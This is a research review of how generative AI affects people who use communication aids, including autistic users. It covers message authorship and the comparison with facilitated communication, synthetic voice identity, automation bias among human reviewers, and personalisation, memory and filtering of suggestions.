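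Most participants also found the portrayal accurate, but few knew enough to judge. One with little experience of autistic people said they trusted the feedback because they did not know much about the subject. The exercise on bluntness was the tool's weakest. Several participants found the character's supposedly blunt remarks neutral and were puzzled when the tool offered replies such as "What's with the attitude?"

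This approach could still remove a cause of masking that better rewriting would leave in place. If the colleague in the earlier example could read a direct complaint as information, the autistic user would have less reason to soften it.

### Whose voice speaks the message

Listeners also judge AAC users by the sound of their devices. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (Weinberg, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examines how well synthetic voices fit the culture and identity of the people who use them. The team surveyed AAC users online and then interviewed six.

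The survey received 692 responses, of which the researchers kept 53. Many came from people who apparently just wanted the five-dollar payment, and some were AI-generated. The researchers looked for contradictions, written answers that seemed automated, and claims to know organisations that the researchers had invented. They then asked the remaining 82 people for proof, such as a photograph of their device. They acknowledge that this may have excluded some real AAC users. Those who wrote their answers with an AI tool could have been especially likely to be excluded, since fluent text without personal detail counted as a warning sign.

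Respondents rated their satisfaction with the available voices at 3.4 out of 5 on average. Personalising a voice was the most common frustration, and 57% rated its ease as 1 or 2. The eight non-binary respondents averaged 2.6 for satisfaction, compared with 3.6 for men and women. The ten people born outside the United States averaged 2.7, compared with 3.6 for those born there. These groups are very small, but the written answers suggest reasons for the differences. One person used a child's voice because it was the closest to gender-neutral, and several Spanish speakers could not find a voice from their own country.

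In the interviews, participants described the voice they wanted, and the voice generator ElevenLabs produced candidates. A language model then wrote a second description from their answers to ten questions about their background. One autistic participant, who speaks English and Mandarin but is not Chinese, asked for a gender-neutral voice. The first voices spoke English with a Chinese accent, which is a stereotype, since the software apparently treated a Mandarin speaker as Chinese. The system also kept producing gendered voices, and the participant said that "none of them sounded autistic".

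Zisk and Niemeijer warn that voice-creation systems can also change or add accents when they work from a person's own recordings. One survey respondent, an Australian, found that their Apple Personal Voice sounded "very American" and was so uncomfortable with it that they never used it.

A Black American participant found the new voices clearly better than his existing device, which made him sound like "a white man and a robot". He said, "For 31 years, I never heard a voice synthesizer sound like me." He chose a voice that reminded him of his late stepfather.

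But a more accurate accent did not always feel more personal. One Argentine participant had spoken for years through a Mexican voice called Rodrigo. When he sent friends a new Argentine voice, they told him it wasn't him. Another participant first agreed that her new voices suited her identity but later admitted, "I had to give you something." Her remark is a reason for caution about all the small studies here, because people who have just spent hours with a friendly researcher may rate a prototype generously.

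Even a voice that suits its user can change without their consent. After ElevenLabs updated its model, the Argentine voice that Weinberg had spent months refining sometimes switched accents mid-sentence.

### Where users differ, and who is missing

Users of communication aids and autistic users both wanted less effort without losing control over how they come across. But the communication aid users in Valencia's study complained that suggestions were too formal, while some autistic users went to ChatGPT because it could produce conventional office language. A product with a single default tone will suit one of these groups badly. Clifton wants to "be the one who decides which the moment needs", so he would need a setting he can change during a conversation.

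How hard typing is for the user also seems to matter. The woman who needed a researcher to click for her liked the interface with the fewest choices. One person's preference isn't enough to establish a pattern, but it is consistent with the larger time savings that eye-gaze typists got from SpeakFaster.

Length of use probably also explains some of the disagreement. One generic joke over pizza does its user very little harm, but the posts about masking describe what can happen after hundreds of small, reasonable decisions to let the model write. No study here followed AAC users of a general-purpose tool long enough to show whether the same happens to them.

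The people in these studies can mostly read, and can explain what they think in writing or through a device. The voice study covers only adults without intellectual disabilities. The conditions listed for the joke study and the voice interviews include cerebral palsy, head injury and autism, but not aphasia. Weinberg's laboratory invited people from its earlier studies to take the voice survey, so some people may have taken part in both the survey and an earlier study.

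Autistic people who speak and write little are harder to study than those who post on Reddit, X or Tumblr. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) partly fills this gap with interviews of 12 autistic adults about AAC, including how they felt about language technology in their apps. Children who communicate with symbols are absent from this research. A study of their views would have to make rejecting every suggested message as easy as choosing one.

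## When AI writes part of a message, whose message is it?

A message can be the user's own even if a model chose most of the words, as long as the user understood it and could have rejected it. If the device answered by itself, or the user couldn't tell what it was about to say, the message may be someone else's. In an earlier AAC technique, helpers wrote users' messages themselves, often without realising it. Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, use that history to argue for caution about language models.

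### Reasoning from a settled case

Their method is casuistry, which compares a new ethical case with an older one that people have already judged. If the two cases are alike in the ways that mattered to that judgment, it should apply to the new case too.

The older case is *facilitated communication*. A helper, called the facilitator, holds the hand of someone who cannot speak, keeps it over a keyboard or letterboard, and "supports" them in pointing to letters. The technique seemed to reveal unexpected abilities in autistic people and people with intellectual disabilities.

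Researchers tested facilitated communication by keeping the facilitator from knowing what the disabled person knew. For example, the disabled person might see a picture of a dog while the facilitator sees a shoe. If the typed word is "shoe", it came from the facilitator. In these blinded tests, the words overwhelmingly came from the facilitator. Facilitators can steer a hand without noticing, so many of them were probably sincere. The American Psychological Association and the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication are among the bodies that advise against the technique or prohibit it.

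Crediting a message to the wrong person can have serious consequences. *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication* describes allegations of sexual abuse that people in the United States supposedly typed with a facilitator's help. It also describes a court that let a girl with a severe intellectual disability leave her institution to attend school, after she had apparently asked to through a facilitator.

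A minority of researchers still defend the technique. For example, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* argues that users add a style of their own. Style is weaker evidence of authorship than a blinded test, because a facilitator may write differently with each person.

Griffiths and colleagues say an AI device would resemble this when the prompt comes from another person or from the device itself, not from the user. The model, or whoever supplied the prompt, then fills the facilitator's role, and listeners credit the user with a message that the user didn't compose. Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that every device with a language model would become "techno-FC", and they accept that the technology could bring benefits.

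### Rain, pubs and Manchester City

They simulated two such devices with ChatGPT. In one, ChatGPT received only a communication partner's side of a chat, as if the device were listening through its microphone and answering without the user. When the partner mentioned rain, ChatGPT replied that rain could be cosy or gloomy. It called the partner's Friday plans exciting and described a pub crawl with a quiz as "the perfect mix of fun and challenge".

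The replies are friendly and fit the conversation, but they contain nothing about what the user thinks of rain or pubs. A friend who heard them might well take them as a commitment and expect the user on Friday, although nobody had asked the user.

In the other simulation, the prompt described a woman who lives in the English town of Mansfield and likes Marvel comics, McDonald's and Manchester City football club. ChatGPT wrote a new conversational phrase each time someone typed "next". In one phrase she was a huge Marvel fan, and in another she praised Manchester City's recent form.

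Griffiths and colleagues point out that whoever writes such a profile, perhaps a parent or carer, may be wrong about the person. But even a correct profile would not support everything ChatGPT wrote. The only information about Mansfield in the prompt was that the woman lived there, and ChatGPT added that it was "a pretty cool place to live", though she may hate it.

The simulations show that such a device is possible, but because no AAC user took part, they don't show how often a real one would misrepresent somebody. A newer model would probably write more natural small talk, making it harder to notice that the user had contributed nothing.

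### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The comparison with facilitated communication is strongest when the user cannot read the output or cannot stop it. For example, a girl who doesn't read yet might touch one of four sentences that her device displays, based on a profile her teacher wrote. On an ordinary symbol board, random touches might produce "cup go yellow", and an adult would see that something was wrong. On her device, all four sentences are fluent and suit the conversation, so she appears to give a sensible answer whether or not she understood it. As with facilitated communication, the adults may overestimate what she has said and miss what she wanted to say.

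The comparison with facilitated communication is weak for a literate user who chooses among suggestions. A facilitator influences the pointing movement itself, so the disabled person has no separate chance to refuse the word. Someone who types initials into SpeakFaster reads five suggested sentences and can reject them all. They can also type a complaint later if the device misrepresented them. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this difference and say it matters ethically whether a user understands and chooses a message.

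Many real cases fall in between. The woman in the joke study approved the model's answer about pineapple on pizza, but the opinion may not have been hers. *Expressing Authentic Voice within Co-Creative AI Partnerships* (Pease and Griffiths, 2026) describes a spectrum of control and suggests that the right point on it may depend on what a conversation is for. That seems sensible, because expressing an opinion the user doesn't hold could do much more harm in a conversation about surgery than in one about pizza.

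### When people suspect the AI

AAC users have good reason to be wary of the comparison. Zisk and Niemeijer write that AAC users already face the assumption that "we are not the source of our own communication". They distinguish actual inauthenticity, where a model's output doesn't match what the user meant or how they write, from presumed inauthenticity, where other people only assume there is a mismatch. Professionals worry that models will alter or invent content. AAC users also worry that people will unfairly judge their authorship. Zisk and Niemeijer cite a 2025 article on predictive text by Holyfield and Williams for this concern.

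This suspicion is older than generative AI. Pease and Griffiths recall an early complaint that word prediction was "putting words in people's mouths". The suspicion can also be far out of proportion to what the AI contributes. The friend in *I, Robot?* kept wondering whether Weinberg or the AI was talking, even though almost none of Weinberg's messages contained any of the model's words.

People can also lose work when others suspect them of using AI. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments in which participants judged texts by invented freelance writers. When participants suspected a writer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the person. Because participants formed these suspicions themselves, some may have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was poor. The writers were not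 presented as AAC users, who might be judged more sympathetically or less.

Frisch and colleagues recommend teaching communication partners what AI can and cannot do, and encouraging them to presume that AAC users are competent. Presuming competence is a good way to treat a person, but it cannot establish who wrote a particular message. *Perspective*, an article that defends facilitated communication, appeals to the same principle.

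### A researcher who writes with his eyes

Readers who distrust all AI-assisted writing would wrongly distrust that of Bernard Muller, who has motor neurone disease and communicates only through an AI-assisted eye-gaze interface. *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (Muller, Tóth and Roberts, September 2026), on which he is first author, compares seven ways of adapting a speech recogniser to one Hungarian man whose speech was severely unclear after a stroke.

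The authors declare that they used Claude Opus 5 for experimental design, code, statistics, figures and drafting, and that they made all the scientific decisions themselves and reviewed and verified everything the AI generated. They ran the code on their own hardware, and an author read every reported number from the output files.

Muller and colleagues compare Claude to a screen reader for a blind researcher. The comparison is fair as a description of access, since Claude lets a man with a severe physical disability carry out computational research. It is less convincing for authorship, because a screen reader reads out existing text, while Claude helped to write new text.

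Griffiths and colleagues end by asking, "who creates the intent and who generates the message content?" Here, by their own account, the authors supplied the intent and Claude supplied some of the content. If they understood and checked the text, as they declare, there is little reason to call it anyone else's.

Readers have to trust Muller and colleagues about which ideas began with Claude, but other researchers can test many scientific claims without knowing who worded them. Muller and colleagues plan to release their scripts, though the recordings and detailed results remain restricted. A script can't establish whether a woman in Mansfield really loves McDonald's, so a listener would have to ask her.

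### Meaning that people work out together

Partners in a conversation often work out a meaning together, each building on what the other has just contributed. This is called *co-construction*, and it differs from the cases discussed so far, in which the user already had a message in mind and the only question was whether the device delivered it.

Griffiths and colleagues give an example adapted from earlier research. A speech-language pathologist and a child look at a personal photograph, and the therapist asks how the child felt that day. The child selects "nervous" on the device. When the therapist asks who the story is about, the child selects "me". The therapist then points to someone else in the photograph, and the child selects "Mom". The therapist writes the answers on a large sheet of paper.

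The therapist produced most of the words and decided what to ask, but every fact in the story came from the child, so counting words would credit the wrong person. A blinded test also has limits, because it needs a right answer that exists before the conversation starts. Griffiths and colleagues note that children who are still learning language may not have a complete thought ready to express. They need time to choose the words, and more time and experience to work out what they think. A polished sentence from a model could end the exchange before they have worked it out.

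Adults also change their minds as they write. *I, Robot?* distinguishes planned writing, where people know what they want to say, from exploratory writing, where they develop their thoughts as they type. The unplanned phrase that Weinberg kept fits the second kind, although he had instructed his model not to introduce new ideas.

In co-construction, unlike facilitated communication, both people can see who contributed what, and either can correct the other. Software can preserve these conditions. Fried-Oken, Jakobs and Jakobs (2018), in *SmartPredict*, describe a pair of apps in which a knowledgeable partner suggests words to add to the AAC user's predictions, while the user keeps complete control over the message.

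Griffiths and colleagues say that a language model could not achieve the co-construction in the photograph example. That claim is probably too strong, since current models can interpret a photograph and ask who is in it. The greater danger is that a device will skip the questions and offer the child a finished story because that is quicker.

### What a reviewer needs to know

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, point out that a label such as "AI-assisted" shows a reviewer where a text came from, but not whether it still reflects its author. They tested how well software could recognise 50 bloggers by their writing. It identified the author of 81.5% of the original posts, but only 15% after a small language model had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism, even though the meaning stayed similar. Telling the model to preserve the author's voice did not prevent most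 of the loss, and two commercial assistants had effects almost as large.

Malik and Awan did not study AAC users, and a sister or close friend may recognise someone when software cannot. Still, their result is a reason not to judge authorship by style. A message may say exactly what the user meant even if it no longer sounds like them.

To judge whose message it is, a reviewer would need to see what the user entered, what a microphone or profile added, who wrote the profile, and which suggestions the user rejected. Suppose a device says, "I'd love to come on Friday, I can't wait for the quiz." If the user typed "Friday yes", they accepted the invitation, but the model added the excitement about the quiz. If the user typed nothing and touched the only button on the screen, it is doubtful that they meant to accept.

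The reviewer also needs to know whether the user can tell the options apart. If the user's understanding is uncertain, a tester could adapt the blinded tests by showing the user a picture that the helper cannot see, then offering four sentences, one of which describes it. Someone choosing at random would get at least eight out of ten right in only about one in 2,400 ten-question tests. A high score would show that the user can pick out a true sentence, though not that they meant every message they have sent. A low score is harder to interpret, since the user may have been tired or bored.

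If AAC users review their own logs, as Frisch and colleagues suggest, they can also rate how much control they kept over each message. But *I, Robot?* cites research on the "AI Ghostwriter Effect", in which people often claim authorship of AI-generated text even though they do not feel that they own it. It is therefore better to ask users about the content of a message, for example "Do you want to go on Friday?", than to ask whether the message is theirs.

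These records would be more intrusive than the log that made Weinberg censor himself, because they would also include rejected suggestions. An AAC user might want them when making a medical decision or giving a statement to the police, but want no log at all during an evening in a bar.

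## Do human moderators catch the bad suggestions?

Human moderators catch many bad suggestions but also miss many. When student speech-language pathologists reviewed AI-generated hotspots for children's visual scene displays, they deleted roughly half of the irrelevant ones. Experiments outside assistive communication suggest that reviewers catch errors best when they can check each suggestion against something they can see or already know. They are much worse at catching bias, because a biased suggestion often looks reasonable on its own.

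### An adult as the moderator

Making a visual scene display takes skill because an adult must choose a few words that suit both the photograph and the child. A parent who photographs chickens at a farm also has to choose them before the child loses interest. *Helping or Homogenizing?* (Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype that suggests the words. The adult uploads a photograph, and GPT-4o returns a list of possible hotspots. The adult can edit or delete each one, add others, and draw them on the photograph.

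The researchers gave bias, stereotypes and hallucinations as reasons to make communication partners the moderators. They also relied on the adult to add personal details. Their instructions told GPT-4o that the child mostly used single words, but left out the child's name and interests, partly to protect privacy. If the model suggested "boy", the adult was supposed to replace it with the boy's name.

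Sixteen student speech-language pathologists at an American university tried the prototype in September 2024. Most had little experience with visual scene displays. Each student built two displays with the prototype and two with Snap Scene, a commercial app from Tobii Dynavox that doesn't suggest hotspots. The researchers varied the order.

Every photograph came with a description of an imaginary child. One was a seven-year-old autistic boy playing in a sandbox. He understood about 25 words and used about 10, and he loved vehicles and playing with his sister Cara.

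### Faster work, larger displays

| | Snap Scene | With AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per display | 77 seconds | 63.5 seconds |
| Median number of hotspots | 3 | 5 |
| Displays with the recommended 2–4 hotspots | about 60% | about 41% |
| Hotspots about the people, activities or social interaction in the photo | 95.7% | 85.0% |
| Single-word hotspots | 78.7% | 91.5% |
| Hotspots for social closeness | 5.3% | 0.7% |

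The students saved 13.5 seconds per display and were significantly more confident in the displays they made with suggestions, but their confidence was not a good guide to quality. Zastudil and colleagues checked the displays against three guidelines from earlier research. The AI-assisted displays did better on only one, the use of single words, and worse on relevance and the number of hotspots. Too many hotspots can overwhelm a child or lead the child to focus on a few and neglect the rest.

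Even the better result needs caution. The researchers had told GPT-4o that the child used single words, so it was likely to supply them. Counting single words also doesn't show whether a child would understand them. The measure treated the boy in the sandbox, who understood about 25 words, the same as a girl in another description who understood about 250.

Social closeness means communication that builds or maintains a relationship. The percentages come from very small numbers, about five of 94 hotspots with Snap Scene and one of 153 with the prototype. GPT-4o was instructed to focus on objects and activities, which probably contributed to the difference. But the students could have added social hotspots themselves, and they rarely did.

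With both tools, the researchers found no hotspots whose main purpose was to express a want or need. Moderators are unlikely to notice that a list is missing something they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

### How many irrelevant suggestions got through?

The students kept 61.8% of the suggestions unchanged, edited 4.5% and deleted 33.7%. Zastudil and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-reliance, but a high acceptance rate doesn't show that unless many of the kept suggestions were wrong. The researchers judged 64.6% of the suggestions to be directly related to the scene, so a perfect reviewer who kept exactly those would have accepted nearly the same share as the students.

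The paper does not report that number, but its other figures allow an estimate:

- GPT-4o made 178 suggestions. If 64.6% were directly related to the scene, about 115 were and about 63 were not.
- The students deleted 57 suggestions, of which 59.6%, or about 34, were irrelevant.
- That leaves 63 − 34 = 29.

Students may therefore have kept up to 29 irrelevant suggestions, or fewer if they edited some to make them relevant. The finished displays give a second estimate. If 85.0% of their 153 hotspots were relevant, about 23 were not. With Snap Scene, the same calculation gives 4 irrelevant hotspots out of 94.

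These are only estimates. The paper gives the number of deletions as 57 in one place and 60 in another, and the researchers may have judged the relevance of suggestions and of finished hotspots by different standards. Some of the 23 could also be words that students added themselves.

By the first estimate, the students deleted about 54% of the irrelevant suggestions and 20% of the relevant ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, so moderation improved the list. Deleting a relevant word was not necessarily a mistake, since GPT-4o suggested more than five hotspots per display on average and the guideline allows at most four.

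The suggestions also brought in useful words. The AI-assisted displays contained about 130 relevant hotspots, compared with 90 for Snap Scene. No child used the displays, so the study did not show whether a child would benefit from the extra words or find the whole screen confusing.

### Did the displays become more alike?

To measure homogenisation, Zastudil and colleagues turned the words on each display into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. They averaged these embeddings and calculated how close each display was to the average. They report a mean cosine similarity of 0.39 for the AI-assisted displays and 0.46 for Snap Scene, and conclude that the AI-assisted displays were more alike.

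As printed, these figures support the opposite conclusion. A higher cosine similarity means that two things are closer together, so 0.46 would put the Snap Scene displays nearer to the average. The paper's conclusion follows only if the numbers are distances, where lower means closer. They could plausibly have been mislabelled, because software often reports cosine distance (1 minus the similarity).

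The researchers also counted how many distinct hotspots the students used. With Snap Scene, 51 of the 94 hotspots were distinct (54%), compared with 56 of 153 (37%) with the prototype. This fits their conclusion, but part of the drop would happen anyway because there were only four photographs, and the more words people choose for the same picture, the more often they will repeat each other. The students used slightly more distinct words in total with the prototype.

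Some repetition is harmless, since almost every child in the chicken photo needs the word "chicken". Losing personal words would matter more. The students added 35 hotspots to the AI-assisted displays, about 79% of them personal, and three of their eight edits made a suggestion more personal. Together, these additions and edits come to roughly one personal hotspot per display. The paper gives no matching figure for Snap Scene, so it is unclear whether the suggestions made students personalise less.

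### What the students did not have to catch

The study did not test whether moderators catch harmful stereotypes, although that was part of their purpose. The researchers counted irrelevant hotspots but not biased ones, and photographs of children playing with blocks or riding a carousel are unlikely to prompt stereotypes.

The study also did not include real AAC users, parents or experienced clinicians. Zastudil and colleagues expect parents and friends to over-rely on suggestions more than the students did, because they know less about how children develop language. That may be true when they judge how many words to include and how difficult the words should be. But parents know their own child and would see at once that "dog" should be replaced with the dog's name. The students had only a paragraph about an imaginary child.

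The students may have been unusually careful because a certified clinician who specialises in these displays ran every session in person. Current models would probably suggest fewer irrelevant words than GPT-4o did in 2024. We can't tell from either point how well a tired parent at home would review a much better list.

### Errors that reviewers can see

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Large experiments on other kinds of work show which errors reviewers tend to miss.

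Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and planted the errors. Each participant saw the original table next to the suggested figure and decided whether the figure was right.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for which figures counted, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 seconds on correct ones, so they did not generally stop to look harder at the wrong ones.

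Adults reviewing hotspots will also find some mistakes easier to catch than others. If GPT-4o suggests "boat" and there is no boat in the sandbox, anyone can see the mistake. Many parents and teachers lack the knowledge to recognise that a word is too abstract for a child who understands 25 words. The students had some of that knowledge, but the researchers did not tell them the criteria for judging the displays.

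In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this extra effort led them to reject fewer figures. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. Effort may also help explain why the students edited only eight hotspots, since editing meant thinking of a better word and typing it.

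People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment shows which errors people miss but not whether they would have done better without the suggestions.

### Bias across many decisions

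*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) compared how 528 people in the United States screened job applicants with and without simulated AI recommendations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two equally qualified candidates were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

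The results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, were:

| AI recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour the other group | 0% | 9% |

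Without AI, the participants showed almost no racial preference. When they saw moderately biased recommendations, which the researchers based on the behaviour of real models, they reproduced the bias almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias only slightly. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

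Even participants who said the AI's recommendations were of poor quality were still influenced by them. When the AI recommended only the non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without AI.

The participants were not necessarily careless in each decision. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so any choice among them was defensible, and a recommendation was a convenient tiebreaker. As with the stories about Ana, the bias is visible only across many cases.

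A teacher who approves messages for a pupil's communication aid could have the same problem. Suppose the software suggests "Can you help me?" for a girl who uses a wheelchair. The phrase is useful, so the teacher has no reason to delete it. But if the software keeps suggesting requests for help and seldom suggests jokes or complaints, the girl's display may make her seem dependent, even though the teacher has checked every phrase on it.

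The comparison has limits. Wilson and colleagues studied race among male candidates, not disability, and nobody's job depended on the outcome. A teacher who has known a pupil for years also has much more information than a stranger given four minutes to review five CVs.

### Does expertise protect against bad advice?

Expertise seems to help, but the size of the benefit varies widely. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine used online workers, who are often in a hurry and have no personal stake in the answer. This suggests that experiments with strangers may exaggerate how often a committed parent or clinician would accept a bad suggestion.

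But radiologists can also follow bad advice in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced ones.

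The early run of correct answers may have made the radiologists less careful. But when Beck and colleagues varied whether participants' first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, it made no clear difference later. Three may be too few to build trust. If a long run of good suggestions does make people less careful, better models could leave fewer errors in total while moderators catch a smaller share of them.

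Bad advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions but wrong advice reduced accuracy below its starting level. The same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. This fits the experience of the disabled researchers who found AI least useful when checking its output required the ability they needed help with.

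Reviewers do better with medical notes. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often changed names, medication doses and details of tests. The clinicians had usually been part of the conversation, so they could compare the draft with what they remembered.

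Clinicians may also spend longer checking. In one simulation that *For the record* cites, they spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. The students needed only about a minute to build a whole display. The times are not directly comparable, because a clinical note is longer and has legal consequences. Still, careful checking takes time, and an AAC user in the middle of a conversation rarely has 4.5 minutes to spend on it.

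According to the same review, omissions are particularly hard to spot because the person checking has to recognise what is missing. This probably applies to hotspots too. A student reading the list for the sandbox photo could see "fence" and delete it, but she would have to think of adding "my turn" herself.

A low acceptance rate can be as hard to interpret as a high one. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the replies that AI drafted to patients' messages. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so many drafts may have gone unused because nobody needed to reply. The 19.4% figure therefore does not show whether the professionals rejected the bad drafts and kept the good ones.

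### Rejected suggestions can still have an effect

Research on writing suggests that rejected suggestions may still do harm, although all these studies treat them as harmless. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about social issues while software offered text that favoured one side. Their writing moved towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the bias or its influence on them.

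Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text. A log of accepted suggestions would miss the AI's influence on these people. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that the team had told people to be careful both before and after, "and nothing helped".

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They found that people writing with AI often start by evaluating a suggestion instead of working out what they want to say. These writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and they did not notice the AI's influence.

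This matters most when AAC users moderate their own messages. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg rarely accepted a suggestion but saw one after almost every word, so the number of words he accepted is a minimum estimate of how much the model affected what he said. He usually knew what he wanted to say. Someone who types "OK" and waits for four possible replies may be easier to influence, though these writing experiments did not test communication aids.

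## What can be fixed before a person has to check the output?

Developers can prevent many bad suggestions before anyone has to review them. They can adapt the model to its user, give it better instructions, change how suggestions appear on the screen, or have a second model check the first one's output. Adapting the model helps most with suggestions that miss the user's meaning, while better instructions and a second model are better suited to stereotypes. Some errors will get past all of these measures, because nothing in the text shows what the user meant.

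### Personalisation and private facts

Developers can personalise a model by fine-tuning it on the user's own messages, as Weinberg's team did, or by giving it a profile or memory. A profile is a short description of the user that the software adds to every request. Memory is a set of facts that the software saves from earlier conversations and adds to later ones. If a woman who usually cancels her order enters the word "coffee", any of these methods makes the model more likely to write a cancellation.

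Adding even one line to a model's standing instructions can help. In *I, Robot?*, the model wrote more accurate introductions once its instructions included Weinberg's name and the fact that he has a speech disability. A user can easily delete such a line, but removing a fact from a fine-tuned model usually means taking it out of the training messages and training again. This is inconvenient if the model mentions family history unprompted, as happened to Weinberg.

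Memory needs the least effort from the user, and popular chatbots now include it. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (September 2026) is based on interviews with 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many told the assistant what they needed but not their diagnosis. One blind participant tells the assistant only that they use a screen reader and don't want unnecessary punctuation.

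Seven participants welcomed memory because they no longer had to repeat themselves. This matters even more to people who type slowly.

But assistants also used stored facts in the wrong context. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers prepare things for them in the morning. Now, whenever it suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. Another participant does research for clients, and the assistant recorded them as working for organisations they had no connection with. A third kept a separate assistant persona for nutrition, but when they asked the ordinary assistant where to have dinner with a friend, it replied that the idea didn't fit their diet.

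These mistakes are mostly annoying in a chatbot, but a communication aid could make them in a sentence the user is about to say to somebody else.

Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. For five participants, an assistant ignored a physical limit they had already described. One of them had discussed their muscular dystrophy with the assistant, but when they mentioned feeling unwell, it suggested that they get up and take a walk.

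Eight participants discussed a button on each message that controls whether the assistant stores it, and four rejected the idea. One explained that they couldn't predict when a fact would become relevant. Five participants discussed a visible record of what the assistant stores and where it got the information in an answer, and all five liked the idea.

The researchers suggest saving each fact with the situation in which the user disclosed it. They also suggest that the assistant announce when it uses a stored fact and let the user reject it with one action. They haven't tested either proposal. An announcement could also cause a new problem on a communication aid, because a listener who can see the screen might read it.

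Participants also disagreed about whom they were disclosing to. Six thought mainly of the assistant, which they saw as a helper that wouldn't judge them, and found disclosure easier than with people. Three thought mainly of the company that keeps the data, and disclosed less. The paper cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents, as long as the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents preferred the AI if a technology company received the images.

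Twelve participants are too few to show how common these problems are. Most were experienced with technology, and only one reported a speech or communication disability. They also described events from memory, so they could report only the misplaced facts they had noticed.

Running the model on the user's own device would keep the messages away from a company. Partly for this reason, Gaines and Vertanen chose a small model with 331 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured next-letter prediction by *perplexity*, which is roughly how many equally likely letters the model is choosing between. Before adaptation, the older statistical model scored 2.55, the small model 2.31, and the best larger model, about 20 times the size of the small one, 2.20. The small model achieved about two-thirds of the larger model's improvement over the statistical model.

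Writing whole phrases in one person's style is harder. Weinberg's team fine-tuned Gemma 3, which can run on a phone, but the model's sentences became much less coherent. Newer small models may do better, but a local model can still show a private fact on the screen in front of a colleague.

### Filters that remove the wrong things

A toxicity filter blocks text that scores above a threshold. Hutchinson and colleagues found that these scores can be high for harmless sentences that mention disability. The scores can also be low for ableist sentences, because people often phrase ableist remarks politely.

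In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, disabled participants gave 175 ableist comments an average toxicity rating of 7.1 out of 10. Three commercial filters, made by Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, rated them between 3.3 and 4.0 on average. A filter would probably also miss an edit that one participant in the memory study described. A writing assistant had suggested changing "with" to "despite having" in a description of an author with multiple sclerosis.

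Filters catch swearing, but an AAC user may want to swear. The filter on Weinberg's training messages removed sentences such as "It's not just bull\*\*\*t I wrote." Weinberg types fast enough to swear without help, but someone who depends on suggestions for most of their words might be unable to swear until the moment had passed. The user should therefore decide how strict the filter is.

### Instructions that reduce bias

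Instructions are cheaper than retraining and easy to change. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested them by having GPT-4 compare two CVs for a research job. The CVs were identical except that one also listed a disability-related leadership award, scholarship, panel appearance and student organisation. The longer CV was stronger, so GPT-4 should have chosen it every time.

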